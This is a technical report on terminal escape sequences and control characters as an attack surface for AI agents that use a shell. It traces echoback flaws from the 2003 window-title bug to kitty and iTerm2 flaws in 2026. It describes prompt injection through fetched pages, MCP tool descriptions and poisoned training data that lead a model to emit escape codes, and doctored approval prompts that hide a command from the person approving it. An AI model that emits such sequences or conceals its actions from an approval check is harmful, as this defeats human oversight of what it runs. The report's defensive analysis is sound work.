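# Terminal control characters and escape sequences as a security risk for AI agents that use a shell

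## How a terminal mixes text with instructions, and where an agent connects to it

A terminal is the window in which a person types commands to a computer and reads the results as text. A program called a terminal emulator draws the window, and another called a shell, such as bash or Zsh, runs the commands. Some of the characters sent to a terminal emulator are instructions that change the colour of the text, move the cursor, clear the window or make the terminal send something back. These characters don't appear on the screen, but they travel in the same stream as the visible text. Anyone who can get text onto the screen, for example through a file name or a log entry, can therefore try to send instructions too. David Leadbeater's 2023 paper on dgl.cx traces this idea to a 1994 issue of the hacker magazine *Phrack*, which printed a small program that made another user's terminal flash.

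This problem now also affects AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. Many agents act by running shell commands. They read files, web pages and tool results that strangers wrote, and they often show their work to a person in a terminal. A stranger's text can therefore pass through the agent and reach that person's terminal with its control sequences intact.

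### Hardware terminals and the standards they left behind

The first terminals were hardware, with a keyboard and a screen or printer connected to a computer. The computer sent the screen a single stream of characters, so instructions to the screen had to be mixed in with the text. This is called in-band signalling. Because instructions and data share a channel, data can be mistaken for instructions. The mixing was deliberate, and Ecma International describes the control functions in its ECMA-48 standard as meant to be "embedded in character-coded data".

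ECMA (1979) dates the first edition of that standard to September 1976 and reports close cooperation with the American committee X3L2. That committee wrote ANSI's *Additional Controls for Use with American National Standard Code for Information Interchange* (1979), the source of the phrase "ANSI escape codes". The ANSI document was designed for screens, line printers, microfilm printers and typesetting, and for "blind" interchange, in which sender and recipient need no prior agreement beyond the standard itself. This suits connecting one maker's computer to another maker's printer, but it also means that an escape sequence has no field for who sent it or whether the sender was authorized to. Digital Equipment Corporation's VT100 and its successors made such controls a de facto standard, and today's terminal emulators imitate those machines in software.

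The simplest instructions are control characters, single characters that trigger an action instead of printing a symbol. The basic set occupies codes 0 to 31. Backspace (08 in hexadecimal) moves the cursor one place left, carriage return (0D) moves it to the start of the line, and line feed (0A) moves it down. Thirty-two codes were too few for all the instructions the standards had to cover, so the escape character (1B) was used to change the meaning of a limited number of characters after it. The escape character and the characters it affects form an escape sequence. For example, the letter m normally prints as an m, but at the end of a sequence that begins with escape and a square bracket, it sets the style of the text.

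Four families of escape sequence recur in the security cases. The byte values below are from Moy, Gildea and Dickey's *XTerm Control Sequences* (2025), the reference for xterm, a terminal emulator that many others imitate.

| Family | Usual prefix | C1 control | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI (Control Sequence Introducer) | `ESC [` (1B 5B) | 9B | Cursor movement, colour, erasing, status queries |
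| OSC (Operating System Command) | `ESC ]` (1B 5D) | 9D | Window titles, links, working directory |
| DCS (Device Control String) | `ESC P` (1B 50) | 90 | Longer messages to or from the device |
| APC (Application Program Command) | `ESC _` (1B 5F) | 9F | Messages for an application |

A CSI sequence is short and ends at its final character, whose code is between 40 and 7E in hexadecimal. OSC, APC and DCS sequences each contain a string of any length, which ends only at a separate terminator. ANSI intended OSC and APC for software and DCS for hardware, and its suggested uses for DCS included loading programs and running diagnostics. Support for each type now varies between terminal emulators. For example, xterm implements no APC functions and ignores the contents of APC strings.

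The 1979 standard treats a character that does not belong in a string as an error but does not specify how to recover. Xterm normally abandons the sequence and starts afresh, but it has a setting that ends a string early, for instance at a carriage return, to accommodate programs that omit the terminator. Two programs can therefore differ in where they end an instruction and resume ordinary text. G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* (2023), Leadbeater's shorter account of his work for that firm, names inconsistent error handling as part of the reason many terminal flaws exist.

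The table's third column holds the C1 controls, a second set of 32 control characters in the range 80 to 9F. Each can replace a two-character prefix, so the single byte 9B can stand for escape and bracket. But UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses the same byte values inside ordinary multi-byte characters. Moy and colleagues explain that xterm in UTF-8 mode may treat a bare C1 byte as malformed text, and that it does not act on a C1 control that appears only after decoding. Leadbeater found a few emulators that do act on C1 controls within UTF-8 text by default. A program that searches only for the escape character will miss C1 controls, which matters if the terminal that receives the text acts on them.

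### The path of a byte, out and back

Modern shells are still written to use a terminal device, so the operating system provides one in software, called a pseudoterminal or PTY. Nguyen's *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (2026) describes the PTY as a stand-in for the old hardware, sitting between the terminal emulator and the foreground program. The emulator connects to one end of the PTY, and the shell and the programs it starts connect to the other.

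When a person types `ls` to list files, the emulator writes the first letter to its end of the PTY as the byte 6C. At the other end, the shell's line editor, which lets the user correct a command before submitting it, receives the byte, stores it, and writes a copy back. The letter appears on the screen because of that copy, since the keyboard and the display have no direct connection. The shell parses the line and runs the program only after the user presses Enter, which sends a carriage return. A few bytes get special treatment along the way. For example, Control-C normally makes the operating system interrupt the running program.

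The program `ls` writes file names to its end of the PTY, and the emulator reads them byte by byte at the other end. It displays letters on the screen. An escape character switches it into a state in which it treats the next bytes as parts of an instruction, until the instruction is complete or a byte arrives that does not fit. The emulator cannot distinguish bytes that `ls` composed from bytes that `ls` copied from a file name somebody else chose.

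A third kind of traffic consists of queries to the terminal and its replies. The 1979 standard lets a computer request the terminal's status, device type or cursor position. A full-screen text editor, for example, might need the cursor position. It writes a short query, and the terminal replies with an escape sequence. If the cursor is at row 12, column 40, the reply is the escape character followed by `[12;40R`.

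The emulator can write that answer only to the end of the PTY that also carries keystrokes. According to *pty(7)* in the Linux man-pages, anything written there reaches the program "as though it was input typed on a terminal". The leading escape character does not distinguish the answer from typing, because arrow keys and function keys also send escape sequences. If the editor is still running, it recognises the answer and uses it. If the query was in a text file that someone displayed, the shell is the program waiting for input, and it receives the answer as input at its prompt.

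A reply that gives the cursor position is only a nuisance, because it leaves a few stray characters on the command line. Replies become dangerous when an outsider can choose part of their content, and more so when they can include a carriage return, which the shell treats as Enter. Leadbeater uses the term "echoback" for a terminal sending back data it has received. According to G-Research, an attack needs both a way for the attacker to get raw text to the terminal and a terminal with either a bug or a sequence that produces a suitable reply.

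### The same bytes on a screen, in a log and in a model

This harmless example displays the word "error" in red. The upper row shows the bytes in hexadecimal, and the lower row shows what they stand for.

```
1B  5B 33 31 6D   65 72 72 6F 72   1B  5B 30 6D
ESC [  3  1  m    e  r  r  o  r    ESC [  0  m
```

The terminal reads the first two bytes as the start of a CSI sequence. The digits 3 and 1 form the number 31, which stands for red. The m ends the sequence and selects the text style function. Of the fourteen bytes, the terminal displays only the next five, which are letters, in red. A second sequence, with the number 0, then restores the normal style.

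A progress counter needs no escape sequence at all:

```
31 30 25 0D   35 30 25 0D   31 30 30 25 0A
1  0  %  CR   5  0  %  CR   1  0  0  %  LF
```

The carriage return after each figure moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the person watching sees 10%, then 50%, then 100% in the same spot. Each figure overwrites the previous one, but the carriage return itself erases nothing. If the program had printed "ok" right after "50%", the screen would have shown "ok%", with the "%" left over from "50%", so careful programs also send an erase instruction.

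A log file keeps all the bytes. Opening it with plain `cat` sends them back to the terminal, which carries out any control sequences again, while `cat -v` shows each control character as visible text. ANSI's 1979 standard included a similar mode, in which the terminal shows controls as symbols.

| Recipient | Coloured word | Progress counter |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal screen, at the end | error (in red) | 100% |
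| Raw log, seen through `cat -v` | `^[[31merror^[[0m` | `10%^M50%^M100%` |
| Language model, given the output unchanged | all 14 characters, as tokens | all 13 characters, as tokens |

In the bottom row, all three percentages appear side by side because a language model works on tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text. It has no cursor, so nothing in its input overwrites anything else. An agent's designers can instead give the model a rendered screen, which contains only "100%". A person and a model can therefore receive different text from the same command.

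Moving the cursor back to overwrite text is harmless in a progress counter, but Leadbeater shows that backspaces alone can disguise what a script does when a person displays it in a terminal. The shell reads the file's bytes, so the cursor movements don't affect what it runs.

### Three ways to connect an agent

Whether control characters and escape sequences matter for a given agent depends mostly on how it connects to the terminal. Three arrangements are common, and a single product may use more than one.

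In the simplest arrangement, the agent captures a command's output through a pipe, a one-way channel between programs. Anthropic's *bash tool* documents a tool that developers can offer to Claude, the company's model. The model names a command, the developer's application runs it in a bash session, and the application returns the output as text. Anthropic's sample code connects to bash through pipes, so there is no terminal to interpret escape sequences or answer queries. A colour code reaches the model as a few odd characters. If the output goes only to the model and the command has no other route to a terminal, escape sequences pose no danger at this stage. They can become dangerous later if someone prints the saved output in a terminal.

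The sample code also uses in-band signalling. The application can't tell from a pipe to a running shell where one command's output ends, so it has the shell print a marker line after each command and watches for that line. The marker is unique, so ordinary output won't be mistaken for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs each command in a separate process.

Text editors, system monitors and other interactive programs expect a terminal and may hang or misbehave when run through pipes. In the second arrangement, the agent therefore holds the emulator's end of a PTY. Zahavi and Wotherspoon (2025), in *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*, describe how Google's command-line agent adopted this arrangement in October 2025. It runs each shell command in a background PTY, takes continual snapshots of the text, colours and cursor position, and streams them to the user,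 whose keystrokes go back to the running program. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists a PTY-backed tool for running commands in its agent Codex, and the tool is on by default except on Windows.

When an agent uses a PTY, any code that interprets the control sequences is the agent's own. To produce a snapshot, that code must work out what the screen would look like, as a terminal emulator does, and it can make the same kinds of errors. If it also answers terminal queries, the program running inside the PTY receives the answers as typed input. An agent that only reads the bytes from a PTY and passes them on does not interpret them at that point, much like an agent that uses a pipe.

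In the third arrangement, the agent runs in a person's ordinary terminal window, where it prints command output, the model's replies, file names and requests for permission. The person's terminal emulator interprets every escape sequence that the agent lets through. If the emulator replies to a sequence, the reply goes to the program reading from that window, which is the agent while it runs and the shell once it exits.

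| Arrangement | What interprets escape sequences | Where a reply would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Output captured through a pipe | Nothing | No reply |
| PTY controlled by the agent | The agent's own terminal code, if it has any | The program inside that PTY |
| Output relayed to a person's terminal | The person's terminal emulator | The agent, or the shell after the agent exits |

Agents commonly combine these arrangements. An agent may collect output through a pipe for the model and also print a copy for the user, in which case bytes that have no effect in the pipe can act as instructions when printed to the terminal. Gemini CLI combines the second arrangement with the third. Redrawing from a snapshot should be safer than copying raw output, because the agent can discard the original colour and cursor instructions and generate its own. But this protects only what passes through the snapshot,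 and the model's own prose and the wording of a permission request may reach the screen another way.

### How hostile text gets in

An agent adds a second interpreter, the model. Prompt injection is text that a model reads and follows as an instruction against its user's wishes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of the user's input, from an indirect form, in which the instructions are in a web page or document that the agent fetches. Like terminal escape sequences, prompt injection is in-band signalling. But a terminal follows a published grammar, so a programmer can list the characters that begin an instruction, while no such list exists for ordinary English.

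Outside text also reaches an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools and data to the agent. Kim and colleagues note that attackers can put instructions in a tool's name or description as well as in the data it returns. Codex searches a stored index of the web by default to reduce its exposure to hostile live pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

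An attacker can use prompt injection to make a model write an escape sequence in its reply, which the agent then prints to a terminal. A sequence can also reach the terminal without prompt injection and without the model having to write it, for example when the agent prints a hostile file name unchanged.

The main human check on an agent's actions is the approval prompt, which shows a proposed action and asks a person to allow it. OpenAI defines an approval request as Codex asking to allow a restricted action, and users can set how often it asks. The check is reliable only if the prompt accurately shows what the agent will do, and in a command-line agent, the terminal displays that prompt.

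*CWE-150*, an entry in MITRE's public list of software weaknesses, covers any product that takes input from one component and passes it to another without properly neutralizing characters that the second may treat as escape or control sequences. This weakness is also called "ANSI injection". Under this definition, the fault lies with the program that passes the input along, which in this report is often the agent.

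MITRE revised the entry in April 2026, partly at the suggestion of Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA, to cover language models. In its new example, a constructed scenario, an attacker plants text in training data so that the model later prints escape codes into a user's terminal. MITRE rates stripping or neutralizing the codes before output reaches the terminal as highly effective. It rates keeping them out of the model's token vocabulary as "Limited", because a model could still spell out a sequence from several smaller tokens. MITRE also gives carriage return as an example of whitespace that a filter might allow, which seems too permissive because a carriage return by itself is enough to overwrite a line. G-Research would exempt only tabs and newlines.

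### Two harms

The consequences MITRE lists run from recoloured text and fake prompts to running code. They fall into two groups with different causes.

The first harm is deceiving the reader. The sequence hides, replaces or invents text, and misleads a person (or a model that receives a rendered screen) into acting on false information. This works without a bug in the terminal, which moves the cursor exactly as the standard prescribes. Removing the sequences from the display does not always solve the problem. MITRE cites an application that removed escape sequences from a file name in its permission dialog but kept them in the name it then used, so a user could grant access to the wrong file.

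The second harm is sending input to the shell. The terminal writes text into the PTY, and the shell receives it as typing, so the person doesn't have to believe or approve anything. This requires a flaw in the terminal, or a feature that gives outsiders too much control over the terminal's replies, and the terminal's developers can fix either with an update. An update won't stop a carriage return from overwriting a line, so the programs that print the text must guard against deception.

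The first harm can be as serious as the second. If a doctored approval prompt shows a harmless command and the person approves it, the hidden command runs with that person's consent and without any malfunction in the terminal.

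## The window-title flaw of 2003 and its later variants

The best-known case in which displayed text reaches the shell as if the user had typed it involves the terminal window's title. H D Moore's Digital Defense paper *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* described it in February 2003, along with several related weaknesses. Moore wrote that nothing in the paper was new, since the features were all documented and people had known for more than ten years that hostile text could be used to attack a terminal. He wanted to find out which popular emulators still had the problem.

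### A title that comes back as a command

A shell often puts the current directory in the window title so a person with several windows open can tell them apart. It does this by printing an escape sequence that contains the new title. Some terminal emulators also accepted a sequence for querying the current title.

Hostile text could set the window title to a valid shell command, then request the title. The emulator sent the title back, and if the shell was waiting at its prompt, the command appeared there as though the user had typed it. Each sequence worked as documented, but the combination was dangerous because it let whoever set the title choose the emulator's reply.

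The user still had to press Enter to run the command, because most emulators would not accept a carriage return inside a title. Moore described ways to get that keypress, such as making the command invisible and showing a plausible error message with a prompt to press Enter. PuTTY was a harder target because he found no way to hide the command there, and its limit on title length prevented an attacker from pushing the command off the screen.

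Moore tested nine emulators: xterm, aterm, rxvt, Eterm, Konsole, PuTTY, SecureCRT, gnome-terminal and hanterm. The paper lists sixteen CVE candidates, then the name for provisional entries in the public vulnerability list. Nine of them concern title reporting, including CVE-2003-0063 for xterm. The others cover a feature that saves the screen to a file, menus that hostile text could alter, a bug that froze the terminal, and unfiltered text in the error log of the Apache web server.

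The list contains at least one mistake, CVE-2003-0067, which attributes the title-reporting flaw to aterm. The paper names aterm among both the vulnerable and the safe programs. When a reader on the Bugtraq security mailing list asked which was right, Moore (2003) answered in the thread *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* that aterm did not support title reporting at all. Gnome-terminal also has a CVE candidate, although the paper counts version 2.0 as safe. The candidate probably refers to version 2.2, which Moore had tested only "indirectly".

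A worse fault in the paper than title reporting was a sequence in Eterm and rxvt that saved the contents of the window to a file named in the sequence. An attacker who controlled the text on the screen therefore controlled what went into the file, without the user pressing anything. Rxvt refused to overwrite an existing file, while Eterm deleted it and wrote a new one. Xterm's developers had turned off an equivalent feature years before.

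Moore thought that getting raw text onto someone's screen was easier than it sounds, because many programs copy text from strangers. Apache kept escape characters out of its access log but not its error log, and administrators often watch such logs live in a terminal. FTP server greetings and saved e-mail attachments could also put raw text on the screen.

Moore wrote that every program would ideally sanitize what it displays, but that users cannot count on this. He held the emulator responsible and said it should disable by default any feature that gives access to files or the command line. Michael Jennings, who worked on Eterm, replied on Bugtraq that he saw no way to sanitize the title without blocking legitimate uses, so he had disabled the sequence for the time being. Moore asked whether Jennings knew of any application that used it.

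### An error message that repeated the request

In December 2008 Paul Szabo of the University of Sydney reported a flaw in xterm (CVE-2008-2383) that could be exploited without the user pressing Enter. A program can ask a terminal for the current value of a setting, such as the text style, with a DCS sequence called a status request. If the request was invalid, xterm replied with a code for "invalid" and then repeated the text of the request. According to Szabo (2008), in the Debian bug report *xterm*, this text could include newlines, so the shell would run a command placed inside an invalid request.

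Szabo considered this flaw as exploitable as the title flaw, since an attacker could deliver the malicious text in the same ways, by e-mail or in a system log that an administrator reads. If anything, it was easier to exploit, because the victim only had to display the text. His small patch made xterm copy text into the reply only when the request was valid. The xterm release that Debian adopted in January 2009 answers a malformed request with a cancel character. Debian's packagers also turned off, by default, the sequences for fonts and for window operations such as title reporting.

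Ubuntu's version of xterm still reported window titles at the end of 2008, almost six years after Moore's paper. The bug that Szabo filed with Ubuntu, *Window title, DECRQSS security*, covered both flaws, and an update followed in early January. Such restrictions can also disable features that users need. Debian's first security update for its stable release disabled font changes as a precaution, and after users complained, a second update made the feature configurable (Weimer, 2009, *Debian Security Advisory DSA-1694-2*).

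The reply that caused the trouble differed from that of real hardware. David Leadbeater, whose paper on dgl.cx is the fullest account of these flaws, sent unknown status requests to a real VT520, a late successor to the VT100, and it never returned any text that the sender had chosen. He concluded that the difference had somehow entered through xterm's documentation of its control sequences, which the developers of several other emulators then followed. The documentation was wrong until 2023, some fourteen years after xterm itself was fixed.

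Xterm.js, a terminal emulator for web pages, had the same fault, and the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) uses it for its built-in terminal. The security researcher Felix Wilhelm found that xterm.js answered an unsupported DCS request by sending the request's text back. Kontsevoy and Jones (2019), in *Underappreciated xterm bug resurfaces in xterm.js, exposing millions of VSCode users*, traced the fault to 2013 and to term.js, the older project from which xterm.js took its code. The "millions" in the title is inferred from the editor's popularity. The xterm.js developers made the program ignore that type of request, and VS Code 1.30.2, released on January 8, 2019, included the fix. GitHub Advisory Database's *xterm vulnerable to remote code execution* (2019) rates the flaw, CVE-2019-0542, as high in severity and lists patched versions in three release lines.

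The dates fit Leadbeater's explanation, since the fault entered term.js about five years after Szabo's report, while the documentation still had the error. But Kontsevoy and Jones do not establish what term.js's author worked from.

### Limited and full echoback

Leadbeater audited mainly open-source terminal emulators in late 2022 and 2023. The audit produced ten CVEs in seven emulators. His list has twelve entries because it also includes the text viewer `less` and the OpenBSD console. Five of the ten CVEs repeated old flaws: two involved title reports in ConEmu, and three involved status requests in iTerm2, mintty and SwiftTerm. Two others involved font queries in xterm and mintty.

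CVE counts also miss some cases. Moore's 2003 demonstration worked unmodified on WezTerm, whose developer then turned title reporting off. Leadbeater's list includes no CVE for that flaw. The kitty emulator returned part of an invalid status request, and its developer fixed this without a CVE.

Leadbeater distinguishes limited echoback, in which the attacker chooses printable text in the reply but cannot include control characters, from full echoback, in which the reply can also contain characters such as a newline or Control-C. Full echoback therefore lets the attacker submit a command as well as write it. Which kind occurs depends largely on how the emulator parses a sequence before replying. The VT100's parsing rules discard control characters inside an OSC string, and WezTerm follows those rules, so its title flaw was limited. ConEmu accepted control characters in the title, so the same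 flaw there was a full echoback.

| Flaw | What the terminal sent back | What the user had to do after displaying the text |
|---|---|---|
| Title report, xterm and others, 2003 | The title, without control characters | Press Enter |
| Status request, xterm, 2008 | The invalid request, including newlines | Nothing |
| Title report, ConEmu, 2022 | The title, including control characters | Nothing |
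| Font query, xterm, 2022 | The font name, then one control character | Nothing, if the shell was Zsh in vi mode |

The last row shows that a limited echoback can be enough for an attack. Zsh and bash each have a command-line editing mode that imitates the text editor vi. In this mode a letter can be either text or an editing command, and the escape key switches from entering text to entering commands. Terminal replies begin with the same escape character, so the shell can interpret the printable characters that follow it as editing commands.

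In the xterm flaw, CVE-2022-45063, hostile text contained one sequence that requested a nonexistent font and another that queried the current font. Xterm replied with the made-up name, followed by a control character that ended the reply. In Zsh's vi mode, that character expands what is on the line, and the expansion can run a command. In 2008, Szabo had listed the font query among sequences he suspected might be dangerous. Debian had disabled it by default since 2009, but the original xterm project had left it enabled, so a user's exposure depended partly on who had packaged the program.

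Vi mode is probably uncommon, but some users have it without having chosen it. Zsh up to version 5.9 switches to it if the name of the user's preferred text editor contains "vi". The developers have since removed that default.

Leadbeater also found attacks that work without the attacker controlling any of the reply's text. Some standard replies contain a slash, and a shell treats a word containing a slash as the path of a program to run. If an attacker has put a file at that path, for instance through an archive that the victim unpacks, a stray reply followed by Enter can run it. This attack is harder to arrange than the title attack, but turning off title reports does not prevent it.

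The flaw can also let an attacker who controls a server reach the computer of an administrator who logs in to it. When someone uses a server over SSH, the standard tool for remote shells, the terminal emulator still runs on their own machine. The compromised server can leave the emulator's reply unread until the connection ends, and the local shell may then receive it.

### Text passed to another interpreter

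Some emulators use the string in an OSC sequence to build a command or a piece of program code. If the emulator does not escape characters that have a special meaning there, the string can run as code. This happens without the terminal sending a reply to the shell's input line, so filtering replies would not help.

Windows Terminal had such a flaw, CVE-2022-44702. The emulator accepts a sequence that records the current directory, which it uses when the user duplicates a tab. For tabs that run Linux under Windows, it put the directory name into a command line without handling quotation marks properly, so a quotation mark in the name could end it early and turn the rest into a command. The attack required the user to duplicate the tab, which might happen long after the hostile text had scrolled away.

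The terminal emulator rxvt-unicode passed the string to a Perl interpreter. Its extension for window backgrounds had a small configuration language, and it built Perl code from the sequence's contents without quoting them correctly. The extension loads automatically when a user turns on certain visual settings, such as transparency, so people could be running it without knowing. The flaw, CVE-2022-4170, was not exploitable in version 9.30, but only because another bug kept the sequence from reaching the vulnerable code.

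Leadbeater groups these two with a flaw that Carter Sande found in kitty. An escape sequence that creates desktop notifications could lead to code execution, but only if the user clicked on the notification.

### The flaw returns in 2024 and 2026

iTerm2, a popular emulator for macOS, had title reporting switched off until version 3.5.0 came out in May 2024. In that version and the next, a programming error made the emulator disregard the user's setting and report titles regardless. Leadbeater (2024), in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug*, called this "essentially another variant of CVE-2003-0063". He judged that it was not trivial to exploit, since the reply could contain neither newlines nor other control characters.

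Two days later Leadbeater wrote that he had spoken too soon. A researcher called Vin01 had independently found the same bug, and had also noticed that another part of iTerm2 could provide the missing newline. That part was its built-in support for tmux, a program that manages several terminal sessions at once. The tmux messages travel in the same stream as everything else. Together, the two flaws (CVE-2024-38395 and CVE-2024-38396) let a command run without the user pressing Enter. Version 3.5.2 turned title reporting off again.

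Mitchell Hashimoto released Ghostty 1.0, a new terminal emulator, on December 26, 2024. Leadbeater immediately ran his collection of tests on it. Ghostty reported titles by default, and it failed the test for CVE-2003-0063. dgl.cx's *Déjà vu* (2024) demonstrates that, with Zsh in vi mode, displaying the attacker's text was enough for the attack to work. *CVE-2024-56803 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, understates the risk by describing an attack that depends on the user pressing Enter. Hashimoto released a corrected version within days.

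Kitty had four flaws of this kind in 2026, all now fixed. NixOS's *Kitty has a shell command injection* describes an error message that repeated part of a malformed sequence, including its line endings, much as xterm had in 2008. Debian's *CVE-2026-54057* records another flaw, in which the reply to a colour query returned the sender's own bytes to the shell, including newlines. Version 0.47.3 reduced this from a full echoback to a limited one by restricting the reply to printable characters.

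The restriction did not fully fix the problem. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72913* describes two other kitty functions that could be combined to run a command, since one wrote printable text to the shell's input and the other wrote a newline. CVE-2026-95832 followed in September, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to stack.watch's *Kitty Kovidgoyal Kitty*, the colour reply still allowed enough printable characters to form a command, and kitty's SSH function could still supply a newline before checking any credentials. Version 0.49.0 fixed this flaw.

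The iTerm2 flaws of 2024 and the later kitty flaws have the same structure. Text from one feature and a newline from another added up to a full echoback, although neither feature was one by itself. Classifying a single reply as "limited" therefore says little about the emulator as a whole. (iTerm2 had a different flaw in 2026, listed in NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail*, in which displaying a text file could run code.)

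### Why the same fault keeps coming back

Grubb (2015), in *Terminal escape sequences*, tested fifteen emulators on Fedora 22, a version of Linux, and found none that would put the real window title on the command line. Many of them shared a library called VTE, so the results represent far fewer than fifteen independent implementations. VTE returns a fixed, fake title, and its source code includes a comment warning against ever reporting the real one. Grubb concluded that most major emulators were safe and that he would worry most about older ones. However, Ghostty was found to have the flaw when it was brand new, and iTerm2 acquired it in an update.

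Emulators share these flaws partly because they inherit them from one another. Moore had already noticed that Eterm's developers took much of their code from rxvt and xterm, and that Eterm shared the problems of both. Hanterm began as a copy of xterm and froze on the same input. Konsole and gnome-terminal, which had their own code and fewer features, did better. Emulators can also inherit a fault without sharing code, as happened through xterm's documentation. A developer who wants existing programs to work has good reason to copy xterm closely, and a list of sequences doesn't show which ones have caused trouble.

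Fixes do not spread in the same way, because a CVE usually covers one product, and developers of other products have to know about it and remember to check their own. Hashimoto, posting on Hacker News as mitchellh, wrote that he had studied Leadbeater's work and made a note to test Ghostty against it before release, and then "quite simply forgot". Leadbeater's answer to this problem is a public test server that tries known flaws on the terminal emulator of anyone who connects over SSH.

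New features can also introduce this kind of flaw. With the title, the font name and the colour query, a terminal stores or receives a string and later sends it back, and each feature looked harmless to the person who added it. Programmers can easily overlook error messages because they tend to think of them as output for a human, but a terminal may send them to the shell. Xterm, xterm.js and kitty all had this fault.

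The most effective change so far has been to turn features off unless a user asks for them, much as Moore recommended.

| Software | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's xterm | Window and font operations off by default | January 2009 |
| VTE library | A fixed, fake title in place of the real one | By 2015 |
| WezTerm and SwiftTerm | Title reporting off | During Leadbeater's audit |
| tmux 3.3 | No passing of sequences straight through to the outer terminal by default | By 2023 |
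| iTerm2 3.5.2 | Title reporting off by default again | June 2024 |
| Ghostty 1.0.1 | Title reporting configurable, and off by default | December 2024 |

A default protects users only while the setting works, as iTerm2's users found out, and only against features that somebody has recognised as dangerous. Hashimoto thinks fixing sequences one at a time is the wrong long-term approach. He suggested, as a rough idea and not yet a proposal, that a shell should be able to restrict what the terminal will accept while another program runs. For `cat`, it might allow only colours, or no escape sequences at all.

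A commenter named aumerle, whom another commenter identified as kitty's maintainer, objected that a shell has only the names of the programs it starts, so it could not determine which sequences they need. He preferred to change shells so that they parse everything they receive. If terminals also encoded every keystroke as an escape sequence, a shell could distinguish the terminal's replies from typing, but every shell would have to adopt the change.

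Leadbeater has published a modest version of the same idea, a few lines of configuration that make Zsh discard OSC replies instead of treating them as input. He recommends it only as an extra precaution, because if another program has already read the beginning of a reply, the shell receives only the rest and can't distinguish it from typing.

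## iTerm2 in 2026: displaying a file could run a command

Two flaws published in 2026 meant that displaying a file in iTerm2 could run a command on the reader's Mac. The first, CVE-2026-41253, became public in April and the second in November. As with the window-title flaw, the terminal emulator wrote to the shell's input, but this time the cause was two newer features, one for remote logins and one for pictures. An AI agent found the April flaw, and the researchers then rebuilt the attack from the published fix.

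### A helper script at the other end of an SSH session

When someone logs in to a server over SSH, the emulator receives only a stream of characters, so it has no direct way to transfer a file or find out what software the server has. iTerm2's SSH integration adds these abilities. Nguyen, writing for the security firm Calif, explains that iTerm2 sends a small script called the conductor to the server through the open SSH session. At iTerm2's request, the conductor identifies the user's shell, checks for Python, changes directories, uploads files and runs commands.

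iTerm2 and the conductor have no network connection of their own. iTerm2 writes its requests to the PTY as if they were typing, and the `ssh` program forwards them to the conductor. The conductor answers by printing escape sequences, which return to iTerm2 mixed in with everything else the server prints.

This is convenient, because anyone who can log in can use the feature without opening another port. A separate channel would also be hard to add. In the Hacker News discussion of the flaw, one commenter suggested extending the PTY so that programs could send control messages outside the text stream. The commenter noted that FreeBSD has something similar, but apparently limited to one byte of data per message, that Linux has no equivalent, and that SSH would also need an extension. Another commenter criticized iTerm2's approach, saying that a program that adds its own protocol to a shared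 stream is responsible for keeping that protocol separate from the rest of the stream.

SSH integration had already had one security problem. In *iTerm2 < 3.5.11 logs input/ouput to /tmp/framer.txt on remote host*, Schaumann (2025) passed on a warning that older versions could record a session in a file on the server, where other users might be able to read it. This flaw did not let anyone run commands.

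### How a file could pass for a session

Nguyen calls the April bug a "trust failure". iTerm2 accepted conductor messages from any text that reached the screen, even if no real conductor had sent them. A text file or a server's greeting or reply could therefore contain a forged conversation.

The forged text began with a DCS sequence indicating that a conductor was present. iTerm2 then started its normal routine, sending a query for the user's shell and then one for the Python version. iTerm2 generated these queries itself, so the file only had to contain plausible replies, written as OSC sequences. The reply to the Python query reported a failure, so iTerm2 fell back to a simpler procedure, in which it composed a command for the conductor to run.

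In a real session, `ssh` would have carried these requests to the server. Here `ssh` wasn't running, so they went to the local shell, which treated them as lines the user had typed.

The lines were mostly gibberish as shell commands and failed when the shell tried to run them, because iTerm2 encodes its requests in base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. But one of those symbols is the slash, so the shell could treat a piece of encoded text as the path of a program, as in Leadbeater's attacks with ordinary terminal replies. The forged announcement also included a field that iTerm2 copied into its final request. An attacker could choose that field to make the last piece of encoded text a usable path. If an executable file was at that path, relative to the user's working directory, the shell ran it.

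So the attacker needed both the hostile text and a suitably named program in the right place. The program was necessary because the encoding kept the attacker from writing a command directly, although the encoding was probably there to carry data reliably and not as a defence.

### What the second condition does to the severity

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41253* rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 under CVSS, the standard scoring formula for severity. That is the highest score that still counts as medium. The rating assumes that an attack requires local access and is highly complex, but needs no special privileges or user action, and that its impact on confidentiality and integrity is high. The high complexity presumably reflects the need for the second file. If the complexity were low, the score would be 8.0, which counts as high.

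Others scored the flaw differently. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33591* (2026) scores it 7.8 because it treats the attack as simple but counts displaying the file as a user action. Tenable's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) also lists the flaw as high. NVD had not added its own score when it last changed its entry in May.

The disagreement is about how hard it is to get the second file into place. A server that sends a hostile greeting can't easily do this, because the greeting doesn't put a program on the visitor's computer. Someone who distributes an archive can do it easily by including both files, which is how Calif packaged its demonstration. The victim only had to unpack the archive, enter the directory and display the text file. Developers do this routinely, so for them the higher scores seem more accurate.

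The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on April 20. It found that a demonstration exploit existed, that attackers could not automate the attack, and that a successful attack would have "total" technical impact (recorded by GCVE, 2026). The flaw was therefore poorly suited to attacking thousands of machines at once, but it could let an attacker do anything the user's own account could do.

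VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution through SSH integration* suggested, as its own inference, that people who didn't need SSH integration could reduce their risk by checking whether it was on. Just not using the feature would not have protected them, though, because the forged text started the exchange by itself.

### Twenty days from source fix to stable release

Calif reported the flaw on March 30, and iTerm2's source code contained a fix the next day. But most people install stable releases instead of building iTerm2 from source, and the first stable release with the fix came three weeks later.

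| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| March 30 | Calif reports the flaw to iTerm2 | 0 |
| March 31 | The fix appears in the public source code | 1 |
| April 17 | Calif publishes its account and the exploit | 18 |
| April 18 | The CVE entry appears | 19 |
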